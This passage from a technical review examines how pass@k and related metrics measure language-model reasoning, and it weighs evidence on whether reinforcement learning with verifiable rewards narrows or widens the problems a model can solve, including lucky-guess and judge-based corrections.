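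Schaeffer and colleagues then turned the argument into a forecasting method that fits a distribution to the success rates and computes the exponent from it. On synthetic data, its relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the pass@k curve. The method still has to assume a distribution near zero, with the ambiguity that Singh and Singh measured. The exponent describes how a particular model's success rates on a particular test set are distributed near zero, so a policy with one strategy could have the same exponent as a policy with ten.

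### The gap between pass@k and pass@1

If pass@k stays well above pass@1, repeated attempts are finding solutions that one attempt misses. It is tempting to treat the difference as a measure of how much exploration remains. On a single problem, the gap is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ,

the probability that the first attempt fails and at least one of the other k − 1 succeeds. It is zero at p = 0, where no attempt succeeds, and zero at p = 1, where the first one always does. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at p = 1 − k^(−1/(k − 1)). For k = 10 that is p ≈ 0.23, with a gap of 0.70. For k = 100 the peak moves down to p ≈ 0.05, with a gap of 0.95.

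If a problem starts at the peak for k = 10, its gap can therefore shrink to 0.10 either because the success rate rises to 0.9 or because it falls to 0.012. Pass@10 is nearly 1 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so reporting pass@1 and pass@10 separately, rather than only their difference, lets an evaluator tell mastery from loss.

A growing gap is also ambiguous. Raising the success rate from 0.05 to 0.23 doubles the gap from 0.35 to 0.70, even if the policy has only improved at the one method it uses. Policy B in the √(ab) example uses two routes equally often, but its gap is zero because both always work.

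### When one success in k is not enough

Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a proof checker or a good set of unit tests. It also helps predict whether further reinforcement learning will find any correct outputs to reward. Other uses require the model to be consistent, and metrics that measure consistency can reverse the ranking of the two policies from the two-method example.

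| Metric | Both methods, mixed evenly | First method only |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| Majority vote over 8 attempts | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.500 |
| At least 4 of 8 correct | 0.637 | 0.500 |
| At least 6 of 8 correct | 0.145 | 0.500 |
| All 8 correct | 0.004 | 0.500 |

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the metric in the last row, in *τ-bench*. It is the average of pᵏ over tasks. For each task, the unbiased estimator of pᵏ is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-sized subsets of the attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark tests agents that handle customer-service requests, such as returning an order or changing a flight, by talking to a simulated customer and using software tools. An agent that changes real bookings can't make eight attempts and keep the best one, so pass^k is useful for deciding whether to deploy it at all.

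GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its success rate had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. For a fixed pass@1, uneven success rates raise pass^k and lower pass@k. At k = 2 the two changes are equal in size, because pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1.

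Later work on tool-using agents, such as *CAST* (2026), still uses pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure robustness separately from quality. For a randomly chosen task, this ratio is the probability that two more attempts both succeed, given that the first did. The policy that uses only the first method gets a perfect score of 1, even though it always fails on half the tasks.

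Majority voting is useful when nobody can verify the answers but a program can compare them. The system samples k answers and returns the most common one, so the result also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If the mixing policy always makes the same mistake on a given problem, its vote over eight attempts is correct 50% of the time. If all its wrong answers differ, two correct answers are enough to win the vote, which is then correct 97% of the time.

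With many samples, majority voting succeeds on the problems where the correct answer is the policy's most likely answer, and drawing more samples doesn't change which answer that is. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest gain from majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Correct answers are rare on the problems newly covered at that stage, so majority voting picks a wrong answer. Without a verifier, pass@k would badly overstate what a user gains from those extra samples.

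The fourth and fifth rows are examples of G-Pass@k, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts is correct. It becomes pass@k as τ approaches zero and pass^k at τ = 1. For large k, it approaches the share of problems with a success rate above τ, which a later metric, Cover@τ, measures directly. An evaluator can set τ based on how many failures an application can tolerate.

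Liu and colleagues drew 48 samples per problem on LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and exam problems, and set k to 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of the 16 attempts had to be correct (τ = 0.5) and 69.5% when all of them did (τ = 1). QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model, fell much further, from 74.9% to 40.1%. On one hard subset, QwQ solved 88.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts but only 11.7% every time, so it could solve most of them, but not reliably.

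Pass@1 averaged over many trials can give a stable ranking of models by typical performance with fewer trials than pass@k. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ran eleven models 80 times on four mathematics competitions and counted how many trials each metric needed before its ranking settled. On the HMMT 2025 problems, the pass@k metrics needed about 70 trials, while a Bayesian estimate that always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy needed about 44. But the reference ranking used to judge the metrics was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials. If two models' pass@k curves cross before k = 8, pass@8 ranks them differently from average accuracy even with unlimited trials, so some disagreement with the reference can reflect a real difference between the models rather than too few trials.

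## Does reinforcement learning shrink the set of problems a model can solve?

RLVR often shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, though usually by much less than it raises single-attempt accuracy, and on some tasks it expands the set. The best-known evidence for shrinkage comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared trained models with their base models at values of k up to 1,024.

### Base models ahead at large k

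For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared five pretrained models with RLVR models that other groups had trained from them and released. The pretrained models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter version specialized in mathematics, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from a US competition for strong high-school students. They sampled every model at temperature 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per response and no worked examples in the prompt. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME.

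On all six benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models passed them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points at small k on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k grew. Coding and visual-reasoning benchmarks showed the same pattern.

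The exact crossing points are less reliable than the pattern. The number of samples per problem equaled the largest k on each curve, so the estimates are noisiest at large k, and a single AIME problem counts for 3.3 points.

Released models also differ in their training data and settings, so Yue and colleagues ran their own training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, sampling 8 responses per problem. They then tested it on those problems, 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and MATH-500. All scores are percentages.

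| | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps produced about four fifths of the total gain in pass@1 but only about 15% of the total loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH-500, coverage was still above the base model's at step 150 and fell below it later.

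Five other reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO) gave similar results. On the held-out problems, their pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of them slightly beat the base model. On MATH-500, all six algorithms beat the base model. GRPO's scores in this comparison are identical to those of its 150-step checkpoint, so the algorithms were probably compared before most of the decline in pass@256 had occurred.

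Yue and colleagues also defined a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. It would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256. On the held-out problems the gap was above 40 points for every algorithm, so none of them came close to turning the base model's occasional successes into reliable ones. (This is a different complaint from shrinkage. A model could keep all of its coverage and still have a large gap.)

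Two remedies didn't remove the crossover. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the base model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

To test whether a higher temperature would restore the trained model's pass@k, Yue and colleagues kept the base model at 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until the two had about the same output entropy. On AMC 2023, another competition set, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Temperature never changes which token is most likely at a given point, so if training has made a wrong step the most likely one, it stays that way at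 any temperature.

### Does the base model already contain the solutions?

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR adds no new reasoning, because the base model can already produce whatever the trained model produces. This is a stronger conclusion than that RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

The sets of solved problems fit this view. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. But these lists record only which problems each model solved, so the AIME list would be the same even if the trained model had solved its 19 problems by entirely new methods.

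To examine the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the trained model to each of two AIME 2024 problems and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.2 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of 1/1.2, or 83%. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so their tokens were on average at least as likely under the base model as those in its typical responses.

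The test used only two problems, and a response with low perplexity can still be very unlikely to be sampled. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, and nearly all long responses are individually that improbable. Pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct responses, which perplexity doesn't measure. The test shows that the trained model's responses are ordinary text for the base model, but not whether the base model would ever put the same steps together into a solution.

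Distillation gave the opposite result from RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its pass@k was well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k measured. So a model of that size could cover more of the benchmark than the base model did.

RLVR also seems to move a model much less than imitation does. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a linear approximation around the starting model predicts the finished one. They used the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.06 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, and 12.73 for the distilled model it started from.

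### ProRL and the case for expansion

Yue's longest controlled run lasted 450 steps. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) that such training was too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model. Wu and colleagues describe the recipe as GRPO with several additions meant to keep the policy exploring. One loosens the limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. Another skips prompts whose sampled responses all get the same reward. A third adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. This copy is occasionally replaced with the current policy, so the penalty slows the policy's drift from the starting model without stopping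 it.

Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that on some tasks the base model failed at every k they tried, while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. They also scored the model's reasoning on a creativity index, which measures how much of a text one can piece together from passages in a large corpus, and the trained model's reasoning scored as more novel.

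The novelty score is the weaker evidence. An old method described in unfamiliar words would also overlap little with the corpus, and the base model may easily sample text that the corpus lacks. Tasks that the base model fails at every k tested are stronger evidence, provided that the largest k was large enough and the failures were failures of reasoning.

### Problems kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested both conditions on ProRL's models. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics, up to 16,384 on Reasoning Gym (a collection of automatically generated puzzles), and 1,024 or 2,048 on the other tasks.

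A correct completion is accessible to a model if the model gives it a probability above a small threshold ε. Each correct completion then falls into one of four groups: preservation (accessible to both the base and trained models), expansion (only the trained model), shrinkage (only the base model) or out of support (neither). If P, E and S are the numbers of completions in the first three groups, the support retention rate, P/(P + S), is the share of the base model's accessible solutions that remain accessible after training. The net discovery rate, E/(P + E), is the share of the trained model's accessible solutions that are new.

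For the second version of the model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, the paper reports 2,388 completions preserved, 48 gained and 175 lost. These are almost certainly counts of problems, not completions. The four groups for mathematics add up to 1,349 + 9 + 62 + 127 = 1,547, which matches the total number of problems in the six mathematics test sets (30 + 30 + 40 + 500 + 272 + 675). The counts also match for each test set separately. Sampling couldn't have followed the written definition anyway, because a particular response thousands of tokens long has a probability far below 1 in 8,192, even when the model always solves the problem. A later paper, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), explicitly applies the same four categories to problems.

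So the retention rate measures problem coverage. A problem counts as preserved if each model solved it at least once, even if the base model had five methods and the trained model has one left. A retention rate of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 93% of its methods. The discovery rate also leaves out changes in method, because a new method for a problem the base model already solved doesn't count as a discovery.

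| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

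ProRL lost 175 problems and gained 48, a net loss of 127 out of 3,404, or 3.7 percentage points. If training hadn't changed any success rates, some problems would still appear gained or lost by chance, but in about equal numbers. A split as uneven as ProRL's would almost never happen by chance, so its net loss is real. Phi-4's split of 23 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

The trained model failed 6.8% of the 2,563 problems the base model had solved, and solved 5.7% of the 841 the base model had failed. A discovery rate of 0.02 next to a retention rate of 0.93 makes the effect of training look more one-sided than this, because the base model had solved about three times as many problems as it had failed.

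A single benchmark can also overstate the shrinkage. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with AIME 2024, where the base model solved 28 problems (93.3%) with 8,192 attempts per problem and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%). If the models differed on only three problems, and each was equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. The score of 25 is also from the first version of ProRL, and the second version solved 27.

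The table leaves out Reasoning Gym, which includes tasks that *ProRL* had highlighted as hard for the base model. Results there varied by task. The trained model solved Boxnet, dice and one-dimensional ARC puzzles that the base model could not, but it lost coverage on leg counting, family relationships and power functions. On graph colouring and palindromes, it reached the same high scores as the base model, only sooner.

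Wu and colleagues also noticed that the checker often rejected the base model's answers for their format, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. The ProRL model had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and mostly used the expected format. The base model did better after they changed the prompts and the answer extraction to accept such answers, and they give this as the reason their results differ from *ProRL*'s. Some of the original failures "at every k" were therefore probably formatting errors, but not all of them, because the gains on Boxnet, dice and ARC remained after the correction.

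On the few OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, its reasoning was still fairly predictable under the base model, with a perplexity of 1.52, compared with 1.32 under ProRL itself. Wu and colleagues conclude that training amplified solutions from the far tail of the base model's distribution.

They also offer a proof that RLVR can't raise a correct completion's probability above a threshold ε if it started below. The proof shows that an unsampled completion's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the length in tokens and K the number of updates. They then let ε shrink to zero, which makes any finite multiple of it negligible, but in practice the threshold is fixed. With a step size of one in a million, 5,000 tokens and 2,000 updates, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. This bound is too loose to rule out much, so the case for the "invisible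 leash" depends on the counts.

Their entropy measurements show that token entropy is a poor warning sign of lost coverage. Answer entropy fell in every trained model they compared with its base, but token entropy rose in some and fell in others. It rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B; in DAPO-32B it went from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both kinds of entropy fell in the AceReason and Skywork models. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-7B started from the same distilled model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

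### Replications, and crossovers that may be noise

Several groups reproduced the crossover in 2026. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K. Their pass@k scores, in percent, were:

| | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
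| Base model | 63.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| DEEP-GRPO | 82.2 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The base model's pass@k overtakes that of the GRPO-trained model between k = 32 and k = 64. DEEP-GRPO, the method the paper proposes, picks a point partway through a failed response and samples eight new continuations from there, so that training includes correct endings that sampling from the beginning would rarely produce. The model trained with DEEP-GRPO stays ahead of the base model, but its lead shrinks from 18.4 points to 1.5, so it would not be surprising if the base model overtook it soon after k = 128.

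*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 20 passes through the MATH training set. GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 78.5% to 68.7%.

Other reports rest on much less evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, reported a drop in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and called the crossover "the whole story". The test set had 30 problems, so the number solved fell from 20 to 19.

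Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, built a test for whether a published crossover is real. Since one batch of samples produces a model's whole curve, a long stretch where the trained model's curve is below the base model's may be little more evidence than a single point. Yang therefore takes the difference between the two curves (trained minus base) on the same problems and puts a confidence band around it that covers all values of k jointly. A crossover counts only if the band is entirely above zero at some small k and entirely below it at some larger one.

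Yang applied this test to nine released RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. The pass@k curves for those four all visibly crossed their base models' curves, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test, and it did so barely and no longer passed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

That result shouldn't count as a refutation, because the three Qwen models from Yue's study trailed their base models by only about 2 points at k = 128, and 1,000 problems are often too few to establish a gap that small. For ProRL under one of the settings, Yang estimates that the test for whether the trained model trails its base would detect a true deficit only 21% of the time and would need 8,000 problems to reach 80%.

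With longer responses and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did pass. One was DeepScaleR. The other was ProRL, which led its base model by 11.4 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.1 at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, showed no reliable loss. (The length limit matters because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models run out more often.)

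Yang also trained four GRPO variants from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A model trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, which agrees with Yue's result for distillation.

### Why a few lost problems are enough

Yang found that RLVR raised the average success rate even on hard problems, although a crossover suggests that training makes such problems harder in general. The trained model's whole deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve and it had stopped solving.

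Training had opposite effects on two AIME 2024 problems that ProRL's base model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On problems like the second, the trained models nearly always finished their reasoning and reached the same wrong answer, often the base model's own most common mistake. Even when Yang began the response with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, the trained model still failed on most of these problems.

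The way probability is spread across the wrong answers helps explain the difference. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% on each of two problems, and training squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. On the first problem, 90 different wrong answers have a probability of 1% each. Squaring leaves the correct answer with 0.01 and the wrong answers with a total of 0.009, so the success rate rises to 53%. On the second problem, a single wrong answer has the remaining 90%. Squaring leaves the correct answer with 0.01 and the wrong answer with 0.81, so the success rate falls to 1.2%.

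In real training the reward also raises the probability of the correct answer, but when that probability is 1.2%, about nine in ten groups of eight samples contain no correct answer to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation: a small number of samples commits the policy to the wrong side of a mixture. It concludes that sharpening the policy helps on easy problems, but that entropy needs to be preserved on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

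### Training length, tasks and starting models

Longer training alone doesn't explain why *ProRL* found expansion. In Yue's run, extra steps reduced coverage. The overtraining study found the same on Minerva and OlympiadBench, where going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. ProRL's own two versions partly fit this pattern, since the second lost more problems than the first (175 versus 163), though it also gained more (48 versus 36).

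The choice of training problems matters more. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy problems, hard problems or the full MATH training set. On OlympiadBench, the base model's pass@128 was 68.8%. Training on hard problems raised it to 69.9%, training on the full set lowered it to 67.9%, and training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4%. On Minerva, all three trained models lost coverage, but the one trained on hard problems lost about 1 point and the other two lost about 5.

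They then continued the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 got worse because the model was forgetting easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The same run was therefore adding hard problems to the solvable set and removing easier ones, and which effect showed depended on the mix of problems in the test set. A test set full of puzzles the base model can't do will favour *ProRL*'s conclusion, while MATH-500 will favour Yue's.

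The overtraining study got a similar result with a different method. It updated the model only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so this version gave every wrong response a negative score, which moves probability towards answers the model hasn't sampled. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective instead and raised pass@k above the base model's in most of its comparisons. In one comparison, its model solved every problem that either the base model or the GRPO model solved, plus three more.

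Clear expansion in the set of problems a model can solve tends to appear on tasks that the starting model does badly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial task based on grammar rules and limited each response to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution doesn't fit within the limit, so the model has to find a shorter one. The base model solved none of the 48 problems in the three hardest groups in 64 attempts, and even with 1,024 attempts it still had no practical way to solve them. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

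*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large expansion on a more practical task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. The starting model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning for this task, solved 85.7% of problems within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, so a much larger k might narrow it further. *KARL* (2026) also reports that the whole pass@k curve rose for an agent that uses tools.

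Small sampling budgets can exaggerate such gains. *PRISM* (2026) tracked coding problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. It reported that the success rate on them rose during training and cited this as a sign of new problem-solving strategies. But a model that solves a problem 4% of the time has about an even chance of failing it 16 times in a row, so the starting model may already have been able to solve many of these problems.

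A base model can also seem to solve fewer problems than it can because it fails to finish its responses. Yang found that one RLVR model scored far higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B at every k up to 128, but the base model had failed to end its response 78% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into finishing, reliability and reach, and finds that reach rarely contributes. It also notes that nobody has yet supplied knowledge that a base model lacks and tested whether the model can then learn to use it through RLVR.

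*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the results of Yue and *ProRL* as two cases of one theoretical rule. Under this rule, a crossover occurs exactly when training makes the model less likely to solve hard problems that the base model rarely solves and the test set contains enough of these problems.

Whether a test detects a loss of coverage depends on the size of k. In Yang's test, at k = 128, AceReason-Nemotron-7B was 0.8 points ahead of its base model. In Wu's mathematics benchmarks, at k = 8,192, it was behind by four problems out of 1,547. ProRL, the smaller model, trailed its base model by 2.1 points in Yang's test and 3.4 in Wu's. The comparison is rough because the two test sets differ, though they share several sources. It suggests that the larger model kept nearly all of its coverage in mathematics even with thousands of samples per problem, and that the smaller one did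 not.

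## When is a success at large k only a lucky guess?

If the base model passes a problem at large k and the trained model doesn't, training has caused a real loss only if the base model could actually solve the problem. In mathematics the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number counts as a success, and this can easily happen in a thousand attempts.

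One problem from AIME 2024 is to find the probability that, if each corner of a regular octagon is colored red or blue at random, some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution in which the base model Qwen2.5-32B counts 20 suitable colorings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. The errors of −8, −16 and +24 cancel, so the model gets the right probability, 115/256. This was its only right answer in 1,024 attempts. The trained model had none, so at k = 1,024 the problem counts as solvable by the base model but not by the trained model.

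### How far guessing gets

If a problem has m equally likely answers, a blind guesser has a success rate of 1/m and a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.238 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.641 |

The first row explains why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. The second row matches a probability task in *Beyond Pass@k*. The task comes from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems, and its test answers take only 30 different values. The base model's pass@k on this task reached 1 by 8,192 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy guessing at random in that range would be expected to solve about 19 of 30 AIME problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

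A guessing rate low enough to ignore for a single attempt can make pass@k uninformative when k is large. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) grades a benchmark's exposure to guessing as minimal if guesses pass less than about 10% of the time. But at a guessing rate of 5%, guessing alone gives a pass@128 of 99.9%.

A model's guesses are often more accurate than uniform random ones, because even muddled reasoning uses the numbers in the problem. Another AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. The base model's solution printed by Wen and colleagues wrongly treats the rhombus as a square, places the intersection of its diagonals on the hyperbola, and gets 480, which is correct. Because 480 is 20 × 24, a confused calculation has much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. The model gave this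 answer in 18 of 1,024 attempts, and a model used to grade the reasoning accepted none of them. A policy that guesses correctly only 0.5% of the time has a pass@128 of 47%, compared with 12% for uniform guessing, and a pass@1,024 of 99%.

Guesses can also be worse than uniform if a policy keeps making the same mistake. This matters for the crossover because RLVR tends to concentrate a policy's answers. Suppose neither model can reason through a problem. The base model spreads its answers evenly over all 1,000 values, while the trained model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time and spreads the rest evenly. Within 1,024 attempts, the base model has a 64% chance of being right and the trained model 5%. If a tenth of the test set were like this, guessing alone would gain the base model almost 6 points on the trained one.

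### Checking solutions by hand

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they took the problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck was the most likely explanation. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23.

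For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that were easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B many times for the answer without any reasoning, and dropped a problem if the model was occasionally but rarely right. They kept problems the model often got right this way, since they thought those were probably just easy. That left 18 of the 30 problems. The base model had solved 7 of these in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They set one of the 7 aside as ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and found a correct chain of reasoning for 5 of the other 6. The trained model had a correct chain on 4 of 6. The pass@k curves on the 18 problems looked much as they had before the filtering. In a similar check on visual problems, both models had a correct chain on 7 of 8.

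These checks establish that some rare successes are real, but they are much weaker evidence of how many. With 24 successes in 25, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 80% to nearly 100%, but with 5 in 6 it runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The larger sample also comes from the easier benchmark, and the AIME sample excluded the problems where guessing was most likely to work.

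Human readers in another study found more flaws. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step and mark those that reached the right answer despite a skipped argument, a logical or conceptual error, or a miscalculation. The share of right answers with such flaws rose with benchmark difficulty. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored far higher on pass@k than when a reward model picked one of its samples, but the gap was much smaller when only sound solutions counted. Flawed solutions therefore accounted for part of the improvement that a better selector seemed able to deliver. The study did not test models that write long chains of thought.

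### Requiring correct reasoning as well

Reading a thousand solutions to every problem is impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer is right and the model grades the reasoning as correct. If d of n samples meet both conditions, the estimate for a problem is 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k), the usual pass@k formula with d in place of c.

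The main judge, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three voting rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two, or all three verdicts are favorable.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the pair for which Yue and colleagues had found a crossover on AIME 2024. On plain pass@k, they likewise describe the base model as catching up with the trained one and even passing it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Two larger judges, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were somewhat stricter but produced the same pattern.

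The paper also lists the counts for every AIME problem, using gpt-oss-120b and the majority rule. The table below totals them as the number of problems out of 30, after 1,024 attempts per problem.

| | AIME 2024: base | AIME 2024: trained | AIME 2025: base | AIME 2025: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| At least one accepted solution | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
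| More than five accepted solutions | 11 | 20 | 8 | 16 |

By these counts, the base model nearly catches up with the trained model on plain pass@k at k = 1,024 but doesn't overtake it on either contest. In the second row, the gap between them is wide, and it is larger for AIME 2025. That contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

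Across the two contests, the base model got a right answer on four problems where the trained model got none. It was right exactly once on three of them, including the octagon problem, and 13 times on the fourth. The judge accepted none of these 16 solutions, so if its verdicts are correct, the trained model's apparent losses were all due to lucky guesses by the base model.

The most striking gain is on an AIME 2025 problem about the area of a heptagon. The base model gave the correct answer, 588, only once, and it did so by adding four areas incorrectly, since the numbers it wrote down sum to about 522. The trained model gave the correct answer 1,016 times, and the judge accepted 978 of those solutions.

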